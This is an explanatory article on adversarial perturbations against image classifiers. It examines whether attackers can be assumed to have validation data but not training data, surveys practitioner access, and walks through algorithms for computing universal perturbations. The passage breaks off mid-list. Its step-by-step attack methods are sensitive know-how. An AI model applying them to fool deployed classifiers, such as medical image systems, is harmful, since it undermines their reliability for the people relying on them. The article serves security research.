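# Crafting adversarial perturbations from validation data when the training set is inaccessible

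## Data splits, adversarial perturbations and where an attack uses data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier err. The usual case is an image classifier, which assigns a picture a label such as "canoe" or "tiger cat". The right pattern of faint alterations to the pixels changes the label, though the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers have studied this effect in deep neural networks since 2013.

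An attacker may need data to compute an adversarial perturbation. The classifier's training examples are often private, so many studies assume an attacker who has other examples of the same kind instead. Experiments usually use the validation split of a public dataset as those other examples. Whether it matters that the attacker has validation data rather than training data depends on how the attack uses data, and some attacks need almost none.

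### Training, validation and test splits

Developers usually divide a labelled dataset into training, validation and test sets. They fit the classifier's parameters (in a neural network, the connection weights) to the training set. They use the validation set to choose between candidate classifiers, to set hyperparameters such as the number of layers, and often to decide when to stop training. Finally, they use the test set to estimate how well the finished classifier performs on examples that had no part in making it. Validation and test examples are both held-out data, meaning that they come from the same source as the training set but the training algorithm never fits parameters to them.

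Held-out data can still influence a classifier. A developer who trains forty networks and keeps the one with the best validation score has used the validation split to choose the parameters, though only from forty candidates.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used in much of this research, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, but the test labels are not public. Researchers therefore typically evaluate on the validation images, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) note in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. According to *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020), most works also tune hyperparameters on them, which can let overfitting go unnoticed. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) avoids this by moving 50,000 training images into a new validation set, training on the remaining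 1,231,167 and keeping the official validation images for testing. So "ImageNet validation images" may or may not have guided the choice of the classifier under attack.

How much does that guidance matter? Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images, then ran a wide range of published classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They split the difference in error into three terms:

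L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new image sets, and D and D′ are the distributions behind them. The first term, the adaptivity gap, is the effect of tuning on S. The second is a systematic difference between the two collections, and the third is sampling error, which accounts for about a point at this sample size. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning explained the difference in error, later classifiers, which had been through more tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning is an unlikely explanation. This is decent evidence that the validation images still behave almost like unseen data after years of reuse, though the study measured accuracy and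 did not test perturbations.

The "same source" part of the definition is less reliable. ImageNet's makers gathered the evaluation images up to three years after the training images, then split the evaluation images randomly into validation and test sets. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class contains mainly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set, and that 34 of the 50 validation images of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires. They also found pixel-for-pixel duplicates across the training and validation sets. A validation image is therefore a random draw from the pool that supplied the test images, but only approximately one from the pool that supplied the training images.

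### Perturbations and their size limits

An attack adds a perturbation v to an input x, which is a list of numbers, and the classifier receives x + v. If v could be any size, the attacker could replace the input with a different picture. Researchers therefore cap the size of v, measured by a norm, at a limit called the perturbation budget. The l-infinity norm of v is the largest change to any single number in the input. The l-2 norm is the ordinary length of v, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

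A toy classifier takes images of four pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255. It adds the first and third pixels, subtracts the second and fourth, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. For the image x = (100, 90, 110, 100), the total is 20, so the output is "cat". The perturbation v = (−6, 6, −6, 6) lowers the total by 24, to −4, which changes the output to "dog". Its l-infinity norm is 6 and its l-2 norm is √(4 × 36) = 12. A perturbation that darkens only the first pixel, by 12, has the same l-2 norm and twice the l-infinity norm, but it lowers the total only to 8, so the output is still "cat".

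Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, a perturbation of l-infinity norm ε can shift the score by ε × m × n (in the toy case, 6 × 1 × 4 = 24). The shift grows with n even when the norm stays fixed. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large shift.

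*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allows a perturbation budget of 10 in the l-infinity norm or 2,000 in the l-2 norm. The average validation image measures about 250 and 50,000 in those norms, so either budget is about 4% of the image. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives 10/255 as a popular l-infinity choice, which is the same limit with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Other budgets are larger. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) gives the attacker very little information about the target but allows an l-infinity budget of 0.08 or 0.1, roughly 20 to 25 pixel levels. Success rates at such different budgets are not comparable. Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works instead of fixing a budget.

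### What the attacker can see of the target

A white-box attacker knows the target's architecture and parameters and can compute how any change to the input would change the output. Definitions differ on whether this attacker also has the training set. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts the training data as part of white-box knowledge and calls an attacker who knows the model but not its training data "gray-box". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) objects that papers use these terms in different senses, and instead lists what the attacker knows item by item. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had done much the same in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), with separate entries for the training data, the parameters and the feedback the classifier returns.

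Parameters and training data are best listed as separate entries, because someone who downloads a published model has its parameters but may never see the images used to train it. That person is a white-box attacker in the narrower sense of the term, but lacks the training set.

A query-based black-box attacker cannot inspect the target model but can send it inputs and observe its outputs. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes three realistic restrictions on such an attacker: a cap on the number of queries, responses that reveal only part of the output, and responses that give only a label. According to NIST, recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

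A no-box attacker cannot inspect or query the target model or access its training set. The attacker works from a sample of similar data, and definitions differ on how large that sample can be. Li and colleagues allow tens of examples or fewer. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) allows a reference dataset similar to the training set, perhaps drawn from the same distribution, and assumes the attacker knows the broad family of models the target belongs to. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that the sample should be small, because an attacker with as many examples as the developers had could train a close copy of the target, which would make withholding the training set meaningless. The ImageNet validation split is about 4% of the size of the training set, a moderate amount by that measure.

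### Three places where data enter

The plainest use of data is the input that the attacker wants to perturb. For a white-box attack on a single input, nothing else is necessary besides the model. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues shows why:

v = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss that training minimizes, θ is the model's parameters, x is the input and y is its label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the gradient's size, and ε sets how far each pixel moves. The four-pixel perturbation above uses this formula with ε = 6. The parameters were learned from the training set, but an attacker who has them can compute the perturbation without any training examples.

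Many query-based attacks need equally little data. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, lists dozens that start from no data beyond the input itself. A classifier may resist perturbation differently on examples it has already fitted, so the split the input comes from can affect how hard the attack is, but the attacker still does not need the training set.

Universal perturbations do need a sample, at least in their standard form. A universal perturbation is one fixed v that fools the classifier when added to most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ask for a v whose norm stays within a budget ξ and for which

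P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

where k(x) is the predicted label, x is a random draw from the distribution of natural images, and δ is the tolerated share of failures. Nobody can optimise over all natural images, so the attacker optimises v over a finite crafting set. The experimenter then measures the result on a scoring set of other images, to check that v works beyond the sample that produced it. (Some methods do without images altogether; *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), an earlier survey, calls them data-independent.)

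The original experiments used 10,000 training images, an average of ten per class, to craft perturbations and the 50,000 validation images to score them. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) does the same. The standard benchmark therefore gives the attacker access to part of the training set, which Zhang and colleagues call unreasonable to expect. Because the benchmark uses all the validation images for scoring, an experimenter who wants to craft from them has to reserve some for scoring or find other images.

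The remaining use of data is to train a surrogate, a stand-in for the target that the attacker builds or obtains and then attacks with white-box methods. Success depends on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on the surrogate also works on the target, and the data partly determine how closely the two models resemble each other. Suya and colleagues sort the attacker's data by quantity and by quality, where quality means overlap with the distribution behind the target's training set. Their top grade covers both the training set itself and a fresh sample from the same distribution. The scheme therefore does not distinguish training data from validation data, and whether it should is an empirical question. An attacker who downloads a ready-made surrogate needs no training data but benefits indirectly from whatever data its developers used.

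*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) defines a black-box attacker as one who draws examples from the data distribution and trains a local model on them, but acknowledges that the attackers in its experiments use the target's own training data. Li and colleagues train a small surrogate for each image they attack, using at most 20 images from two classes, including the attacked image. On ImageNet, the images they attack come from the validation split.

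### Fooling rate and attack success rate

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The attack success rate, in its common untargeted form, is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. Five invented predictions show the difference.

| Image | True label | Prediction before | Prediction after | Label changed? | Right before, wrong after? |
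|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | yes | yes |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog | no | no |
| 3 | bird | bird | cat | yes | yes |
| 4 | cat | dog | bird | yes | excluded |
| 5 | dog | cat | dog | yes | excluded |

The perturbation changes four of the five predicted labels, so the fooling rate is 80%. The classifier originally labelled only images 1, 2 and 3 correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel two of them, so the success rate is 67%. Image 5 counts towards the fooling rate even though the perturbation corrected the classifier's mistake. Accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

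For a classifier with accuracy a, the two measures are related by

fooling rate = a × (attack success rate) + (1 − a) × w

where w is the share of already misclassified inputs whose label changes. In the table this is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. With a very accurate classifier the second term hardly matters. With a weak one it does: AlexNet, an early network that still serves as a target in universal-perturbation papers, gets 56.5% of the ImageNet validation images right in the measurements of Recht and colleagues, so more than four images in ten enter its fooling rate and not its success rate. Classifiers are usually more accurate on their training sets, which means that the gap between the two measures can itself depend on the split. The fooling rate has one practical advantage, in that it needs no true labels.

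Papers use "fooling rate" and "attack success rate" inconsistently. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) counts any change of label as fooling, as the universal-perturbation literature does. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar target recognition, treats the two terms as one metric and computes it over correctly classified inputs only. *SoundBreak* (2026), on audio attacks, applies the same restriction to its "attack success rate" so that the classifier's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the figure. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines the success rate as the share of inputs from other classes that end up in one class the attacker chooses. This is much harder than just changing the label, so a 60% success rate by this definition would be a stronger result than a 60% fooling rate.

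## Why attackers are assumed to have validation data but not training data

An attacker needs a sample of inputs to compute a universal perturbation or train a surrogate model. In many studies, the attacker takes that sample from the validation split and has no access to the training set. This assumption makes more sense if "validation data" stands for suitable inputs that the attacker gathered without the developer's help. It is odd if taken literally, because developers usually keep the two files in the same place, so an attacker who reached one could probably copy the other.

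### Three meanings of "validation access"

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 95,000 of its own chest X-rays and keeps another 5,000 for validation. An attacker with "validation access" might have those 5,000 files. The attacker might instead have X-rays of later patients, taken on the same machines but never seen by the developers, or only X-rays from a public research collection.

| What the attacker has | How the attacker could get it | Likeness to the training set |
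|---|---|---|
| The developer's validation file | A leak, a theft, or publication by the developer | Very close: usually a random draw from the same collection, with the same labels and preparation |
| A fresh sample from the same source | Collecting inputs where the developer collected them | Close, if the attacker knows the source and copies the procedure |
| Similar public data | Downloading a dataset or searching the web | Uncertain: classes, cameras and framing may all differ |

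An attacker who has the hospital's validation file probably has its training file too. But a radiographer could well have later X-rays from the same machines, and anyone can download a public collection. Data like the public collection, which come from a different source than the target's training set, are called proxy data.

Researchers usually use the developer's validation set to represent a fresh sample because the images already exist, have labels, and were not used to fit the model's parameters, and because others can repeat the experiment. If the developer split the collection at random, the validation set is also a statistically fair substitute for new images from the same source.

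A real attacker, however, has no validation split and has to collect data. Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set carefully and still ended up with slightly harder images than the original, and few attackers would take as much care. Data that they believe comes from the training distribution will often be proxy data to some degree, whereas a validation split doesn't have this mismatch.

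The ImageNet validation split is also labeled with the developer's own categories and has the same number of images in every class. An attacker who collects photographs from the web gets many photographs of dogs and few of planetariums, and has to label them by hand. This matters a good deal for training a surrogate, but little for a white-box universal perturbation, because the attacker can use the target's own predictions as labels.

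A public validation split also gives an experimenter more data than a real attacker might be able to collect. Suya and colleagues use the example of face recognition, where an attacker might find a few photographs taken in the same setting as the target's training images but would struggle to get a large number. Because ImageNet's training and validation sets share some duplicate images, an attacker with the validation split even has a few training examples.

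Nearly all of these differences favour the attacker, so a result from a validation split is probably near the upper end of what someone collecting their own data could achieve.

Substituting validation data for training data also leaves almost unstudied the attacker who has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's distribution. In their survey, Suya and colleagues found that complete overlap was the most explored setting without queries, although they consider no overlap the closest match to commercial services with proprietary training data. They found no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data but partial or no overlap. Yet they expect such attackers to be common, and give the example of someone who uses ImageNet against a medical image classifier.

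### Private data, observable inputs and released weights

Attackers are assumed to lack the training set mainly because developers have reasons to keep it private and rarely have to show it to anyone. It may contain medical records or customers' files, or it may have cost a lot to assemble. A deployed classifier's inputs, however, come from outside, where other people can see them, collect them or make their own.

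*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture and proprietary training data from its users' computers. An attacker cannot download those data, but can gather or write any number of programs.

*SoK: The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists possible attackers on healthcare AI by role. Clinicians and nurses typically see both the input data and the preliminary outputs. Patients generally have no direct access to the system, though with telemedicine they supply some of its inputs. A rival company has domain expertise. None of these people needs the training set to know what a typical input looks like, and a clinician might have thousands of examples.

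Inputs collected at deployment can differ from held-out data. If a hospital trained its classifier on images from an old scanner and has since bought a new one, an attacker who collects this year's X-rays has a sample that matches what the classifier receives now but differs from its training data. That sample may even be better for fooling the classifier now, but a random validation split does not represent it.

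The assumption also fits released models, because a developer can publish a model's parameters and keep the training data private. For example, anyone can download the weights of CLIP, an image and text model that OpenAI released in 2021, but OpenAI did not publish the 400 million image and caption pairs used to train it. NIST lists access to data "distributed identically to the training data" as a common assumption about partly informed attackers. A fresh sample from the same source meets that description, so the attacker does not need the developer's training set.

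### What developers report about access

To measure how often training data is inaccessible in practice, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, Twitter, Slack communities and personal contacts between April and July 2023, and asked each person to answer for one project.

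Of these practitioners, 71.6% said that third parties could not access the training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. The rest gave another answer or none. On this evidence, the assumption that outsiders lack the training set is usually correct.

Grosse and colleagues also counted which kinds of access occur together. These were the most frequent combinations, as shares of all 271 respondents:

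| Share of respondents | Training data | Sending inputs | Model parameters | Seeing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.8% | no | yes | no | yes |
| 25.1% | no | no | no | no |
| 7.4% | no | yes | no | no |
| 2.6% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1.8% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.8% | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Work on universal perturbations usually assumes an attacker who has the model's parameters but no training data. Only 1.8% of survey respondents, about five people, described a system open to that attacker, and the same number described a system with everything open, including training data. These numbers are far too small to support a conclusion, but they do suggest some caution. Although training data are mostly private across all systems, the survey cannot show that this is also true of systems with public parameters.

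An outsider could obtain the model's parameters and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires, for 4.1% of respondents. Without the parameter requirement, the figure rose to 34.6%.

Grosse and colleagues use "test data" to mean the inputs that a system receives during deployment, so the top row of the table does not directly support the validation-data assumption. They measured access by asking how many outputs a third party could query from the model over its whole time in service. Of the respondents, 39.5% said that querying was possible and 48.1% said that it was not. An outsider with this kind of access can send inputs to the model, but may or may not have the data that the developer set aside for validation or testing. The questionnaire asked separately who could access the test data, but the figures in the table and for evasion come from the question about queries.

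The 32.8% of respondents who kept their training data closed but allowed queries did not report releasing a validation split. Anyone who can query a model must have some inputs, but the survey does not record how many they have or how closely these resemble the training data. Grosse and colleagues do support the assumption more generally, arguing that some images of the right kind can be enough to attack an image classifier, even if they are not the ones the developer used.

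The survey has other limits. Its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, its respondents come disproportionately from Europe and North America, and they could only report access routes they knew about. It also provides little evidence about image classifiers. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, whereas a typical ImageNet photograph has about 150,000, and datasets resembling ImageNet were uncommon.

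In a newer survey by Chang and colleagues, 106 healthcare workers in the United States rated how realistic various threats seemed and how feasible it would be for an attacker to gain particular capabilities. Nurses were the largest group, at 24.5%, and one respondent (0.9%) was an IT administrator. The survey is useful for learning what clinical staff worry about, but most of them would have no way of knowing who can open a classifier's training file, so it does not update the 71.6% figure.

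### Public data inside private datasets

The assumption that attackers lack the training data is false for most of the classifiers that researchers attack. Researchers download a network trained on ImageNet, then compute a perturbation from the validation images as if the 1.28 million training images were secret, though a real attacker could use those too. The experiment simulates an attack on a network whose training data is private. This is a reasonable way to do research, as long as nobody concludes that the tested network's own training data is private.

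Some deployed systems are in the same position. Suya and colleagues point out that a developer may use a public dataset, and that this may be publicly known.

A more difficult objection is that some private datasets contain public material. Among the respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey whose training data were inaccessible, 47.1% used no data from public sources such as the internet. But at least 42% reported that 1% or more of their data came from public sources, and about 17% reported more than half. In those cases an outsider cannot open the finished dataset but may already have a good part of its contents. The outsider may not know, however, which public images the developer used.

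Fine-tuning also weakens the assumption that attackers lack the training data. Of all respondents, 48.1% took a third-party model and trained it further on their own data. The original model's training data may be public even when the data the developer added is private.

This objection may apply less to experienced developers. Companies with more mature AI projects tended to take less of their training data from public sources, although the correlation was weak (−0.24).

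Some attackers fall between having the training set and having only held-out data. An attacker who downloads images from the web to attack a classifier trained partly on web images has some images that were in the training set and some that were not, in unknown proportions, so a validation split with no training images in it represents this attacker poorly.

### Granting the attacker everything

Some researchers think a security test should not depend on what an attacker is likely to have. Two 2017 papers on universal perturbations disagree on this.

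In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) train a network that turns random noise into universal perturbations. They assume a "worst-case scenario with respect to data access", in which the attacker knows and can use any of the target's training examples. They adopt this assumption from earlier work and decline to discuss whether it is realistic.

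*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) considers it unreasonable to expect an attacker to have the training data. It argues that existing methods are unsuitable for practical attacks because they need a minimum amount of this data to work at all, and their fooling rates rise with more of it. The paper's own method computes a perturbation from the target network alone.

The two papers are closer in practice than in their stated assumptions. For ImageNet, Hayes and Danezis did not use the target's training images at all. They took the 50,000 validation images, crafted perturbations from 40,000 of them and scored the results on the other 10,000, with every class equally represented in both parts. They call the 40,000 images a "training set", but the images trained the perturbation generator and had no part in fitting the target classifiers. With a perturbation budget of 10 in the l-infinity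 norm, the three targets misclassified between 77% and 88% of the scoring images, compared with 22% to 29% of clean ones. So the ImageNet attack succeeded without the access that its threat model allowed. (Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, do split the data into the usual 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images.)

Mopuri and Garg offer no evidence that training data are generally unavailable, though a later survey by Grosse and colleagues supported the claim. Their argument also assumes that attackers who cannot get the training set have no images, but someone who can download a classifier of everyday objects can also photograph such objects. Even their data-free method can use images, since one of its two stopping rules checks the fooling rate on a small held-out set.

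Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Someone who tests a defence wants to know whether any attacker could break it, and a defence that survives an attacker with the parameters and the training set should also survive one with less. NIST justifies the very strong assumptions of white-box testing in this way, as a means of measuring vulnerability to worst-case adversaries and evaluating mitigations. Someone who claims that outsiders can attack a particular product needs to show that outsiders could get what the attack requires, and a successful attack that used the private training set does not show this.

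*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) goes further toward the worst case by giving an auditor the model, the training data and the training procedure, and letting the auditor alter some training examples. The auditor picks images that are easy to push over a reference model's decision boundary, changes each label to the runner-up class, and trains the defended classifier on the altered data. The auditor then looks for a small perturbation that restores the original label.

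On CIFAR-10, with a standard defence that trains on perturbed images, the ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of inputs. The audit succeeded on 91.1% of the altered images whose false label the classifier had learned. The auditor selected and mislabelled those images to expose weaknesses, so the 91.1% doesn't estimate how often an outsider could succeed on ordinary inputs.

Jung and Szyller also distinguish the auditor from the attacker. Their attacker has the classifier's architecture, parameters and gradients but cannot change the training data. This distinction addresses part of the dispute, because a developer can use the training set to look for weaknesses without assuming that an attacker has it.

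Crafting perturbations from the training set overstates the attacker's access. It also overstates the danger if training images produce stronger perturbations than held-out images, but not if both work equally well.

### Two definitions of the no-box attacker

Formal threat models make some of these choices explicit. The no-box attacker depends most on data, and two papers differ considerably on what data that attacker has.

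In *Adversarial Example Games*, the attacker trains a representative classifier on a reference dataset similar to the target's training data. This classifier comes from a hypothesis class, a set of possible classifiers that includes the target. The attacker also has the examples to perturb, which the paper treats as part of the task because the attacker can't alter an input without having it.

The method built on this definition shows what the reference data are for. A generator g produces perturbed examples within the budget, and a representative classifier f tries to label them correctly. They play against each other over the quantity

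E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)] + λ · E_ref[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where ℓ is the classifier's loss, x and y are an example and its label, and z is random noise. The first average runs over the examples that the attacker wants to perturb, and the second over the reference dataset. The generator tries to make the total large and the classifier tries to make it small.

Without the second term, f could learn to resist perturbations but classify normal images badly. Real targets usually do well on normal images, so the second term pushes f towards classifiers that the target could plausibly be. λ sets the term's weight, and *Adversarial Example Games* reports that it must be above zero for the most effective attacks. The reference data help narrow down what the unknown target could be, so they should resemble the training data but do not have to be the same examples.

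*Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* assumes the attacker has only some samples that the target would classify correctly with high probability. The definition does not require the samples to come from a particular distribution, so photographs from the attacker's own phone would qualify if the target were likely to classify them correctly. The attacker has to guess whether it would, because checking would require querying the target.

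A validation split satisfies both definitions, at least when the classifier is accurate. Neither definition requires the developer's own split, so similar public data might satisfy either, depending on how strictly one reads "similar" and whether the target classifies the images correctly.

The two papers differ most in how much data they allow the attacker. *Adversarial Example Games* sets no limit on the size of the reference dataset, whereas *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* assumes a small sample, arguing that withholding the training set is meaningless if the attacker has a held-out set just as large.

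This argument is convincing for an attacker who wants to train a surrogate. Two large samples from one source should produce similar classifiers, so it would be strange to consider a system protected because the attacker had only one of them. But the argument doesn't establish how large the sample must be. In the paper's experiments, attacks using one image per class came within about 3% of the success rate of attacks using the full training data, which suggests that even a tiny sample can support an effective attack.

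The argument is also less complete for other uses of data. Even a held-out set as large as the training set would contain only examples that the target classifier never fitted. If the classifier responds differently to examples it has fitted, a universal perturbation computed from those examples could differ from one computed from any number of held-out examples, in which case restricting the attacker to validation data would still matter.

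### Partial knowledge of the training set

Between the full training set and a wholly separate sample there are many intermediate cases, and the FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues is an attempt to describe them. The name stands for four things on which attackers can differ:

- Features: which parts of the input representation the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the learning method and its parameters.
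- Instances: which labelled examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Suciu and colleagues classify attackers by whether they know all or part of the training set, and whether the examples they know are enough to train a robust classifier. They also allow for an attacker who has none of the original examples and must approximate the training set by collecting others independently. These independently collected examples are the fresh sample, or proxy data, in the validation-access assumption.

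The instance dimension describes a web-scraped dataset better than a label such as "gray-box" does, because an attacker can have 30% of the training set and another 10,000 images from elsewhere. Suciu and colleagues mark this dimension as irrelevant for a well-known white-box attack on single inputs, because that attack needs no training examples.

They then tested an existing attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, running 100 attacks at each of several levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier succeeded 80% of the time. Other attackers had 70% of the training set, or 80% of it plus extra examples from the same distribution. Success fell as low as 19%, and they conclude that it drops sharply when the attacker has fewer of the victim's training examples.

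That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The attacker with full knowledge could work on the victim's own network, while the others had to train a substitute and rely on the attack transferring, so the fall reflects the loss of the parameters as well as the data. Every attacker also had at least 70% of the original training set. The experiment did not test an attacker with only fresh examples, which is the attacker the FAIL model describes and most validation-split experiments are meant to represent.

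Risk assessment has begun to use similar distinctions. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) includes a questionnaire that a system's owner fills in separately for each kind of attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The owner scores the attacker's knowledge of the training data and of surrogate data separately, from zero to one. The owner of the hospital's X-ray classifier could give a radiographer a low score for training data and a high one for surrogate data, and give an outsider with a public X-ray collection an intermediate score for surrogate data.

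## Computing a universal perturbation from a held-out sample

Suppose an attacker has a network's parameters and some held-out images, and wants one perturbation that will also work on images nobody has collected yet. The attacker is looking for the v that maximises

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

where k(x) is again the predicted label and ξ the perturbation budget. In practice, the attacker maximises the fooling rate on a crafting set x₁, …, xₘ instead:

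(1/m) Σ 1[k(xᵢ + v) ≠ k(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Neither formula contains the training set or a true label.

This count is hard to maximise directly because a tiny change to v usually changes no labels. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use it to improve v. The methods in this section replace the count with something easier to optimise, and they differ in what they need from the images.

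The crafting set also can't be used to score the perturbation. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for any fixed perturbation. With probability at least 1 − η, the average over N samples of a quantity between 0 and C is within C√(log(4/η)/2N) of its true mean. For a fooling rate, C is 1, so with η = 0.05 the error is at most 0.7 percentage points for 50,000 images and 18.5 points for 64. But the bound assumes that v does not depend on the sample, and an attacker chooses v because it does well on the crafting set. The fooling rate measured on that set therefore tends to be higher than the true rate.

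### Iterative DeepFool

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* builds up v one image at a time. It relies on DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change, in the l-2 norm, that alters the label of a single input. DeepFool treats the decision boundaries near the input as flat, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The universal method goes as follows:

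1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take an image xᵢ from the crafting set. If v already changes its label, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from xᵢ + v to find the smallest extra perturbation Δv that changes the label.
4. Add Δv to v, then project the result back into the budget. For the l-infinity norm, this means cutting any pixel change larger than ξ back to ξ.
5. After a pass through all the images, measure the fooling rate on the crafting set. Stop if it exceeds the target, and otherwise make another pass.

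In a small example, there are three images of two pixels each, and the perturbation v has an l-infinity budget of 2. Image A changes label when the first entry of v reaches 2, image B when the second entry reaches 1, and image C when the two entries add up to 4. The first pass adds (2, 0) for image A and (0, 1) for image B, so v is (2, 1) when it reaches image C. The entries add up to 3, and the shortest step that brings the sum to 4 is (0.5, 0.5). This gives (2.5, 1.5), which the projection cuts to (2, 1.5), so image C keeps its label. The next pass moves v to (2, 1.75) and the one after that to (2, 1.875), with later passes approaching (2, 2). With a budget of 3, the first pass would have changed all three labels.

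The projection can undo part of what the previous step achieved, and Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the method is not guaranteed to converge. The result also depends on the order of the images. Five shuffles of one crafting set gave five nearly perpendicular perturbations, so a network has many universal perturbations and each run finds one of them.

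With 10,000 training images and an l-infinity budget of 10, the method fooled six networks on between 77.8% and 93.7% of the ImageNet validation images. It uses no true labels, because it only compares each network's predictions before and after the perturbation. The images also don't have to come from the training set. An attacker could use unlabelled photographs from another source, though how well the perturbation worked would depend on how closely they resembled the images under attack.

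### Mini-batch gradient ascent

DeepFool solves a small optimisation problem for every image that v fails to fool, which makes the iterative method slow. Shafahi and colleagues replace the count of changed labels with the classifier's own training loss and maximise

(1/N) Σ min{ℓ(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), β} subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the label yᵢ. The loss rises smoothly as that probability falls, so its gradient is useful even while the predicted label stays the same. For each mini-batch of images (128 in the CIFAR-10 experiment), the attacker averages the gradients of the loss with respect to v, moves v a step in the direction of that average, and projects it back into the budget.

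β caps each image's loss because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Without the cap, the optimiser could raise the average by making the classifier extremely wrong about only a few images. On the Inception-v3 network, β = 9 worked better than no cap. At that value, an image's loss stops increasing once the probability of its label drops below e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000.

The perturbation's effect also depends heavily on the type of gradient step. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.2% accuracy, perturbations computed with plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.6%, while those computed with only the sign of each gradient entry reduced it to 13.8%.

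Shafahi and colleagues compared their method with iterative DeepFool on ImageNet, giving both the same 5,000 training images and ten passes through them.

| Network | Accuracy on clean validation images | After iterative DeepFool | After gradient ascent | Time, iterative DeepFool | Time, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% | 9,856 s | 482 s |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 6,076 s | 953 s |

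Iterative DeepFool might have caught up with more passes, but at these speeds few attackers would wait for it.

Gradient ascent on this loss needs a label for each image, but the attacker can use the network's own predictions on the clean images, which are also the reference for the fooling rate. Zhang and colleagues also describe Cos-UAP, a method whose loss is based on cosine similarity and doesn't need true labels. In their survey's comparison, Cos-UAP has fooling rates of 97% on VGG-16 and 96% on VGG-19, compared with 78% on both for iterative DeepFool. Those figures come from attacks with access to ImageNet's training images, but they suggest that an attacker loses little by having no labels.

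### One direction from 64 held-out images

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, ask whether someone who has the model and a handful of test inputs, but no training data, can construct a universal attack efficiently. They describe iterative DeepFool as requiring training data. That is true of its original experiments, but not of the algorithm, and Kamath and colleagues themselves run it on held-out images as a comparison. What their own method adds is simplicity:

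1. Take n held-out images and run an ordinary single-input attack on each, which gives perturbations a₁, …, aₙ.
2. Divide each perturbation by its l-2 norm to get unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ.
3. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix.
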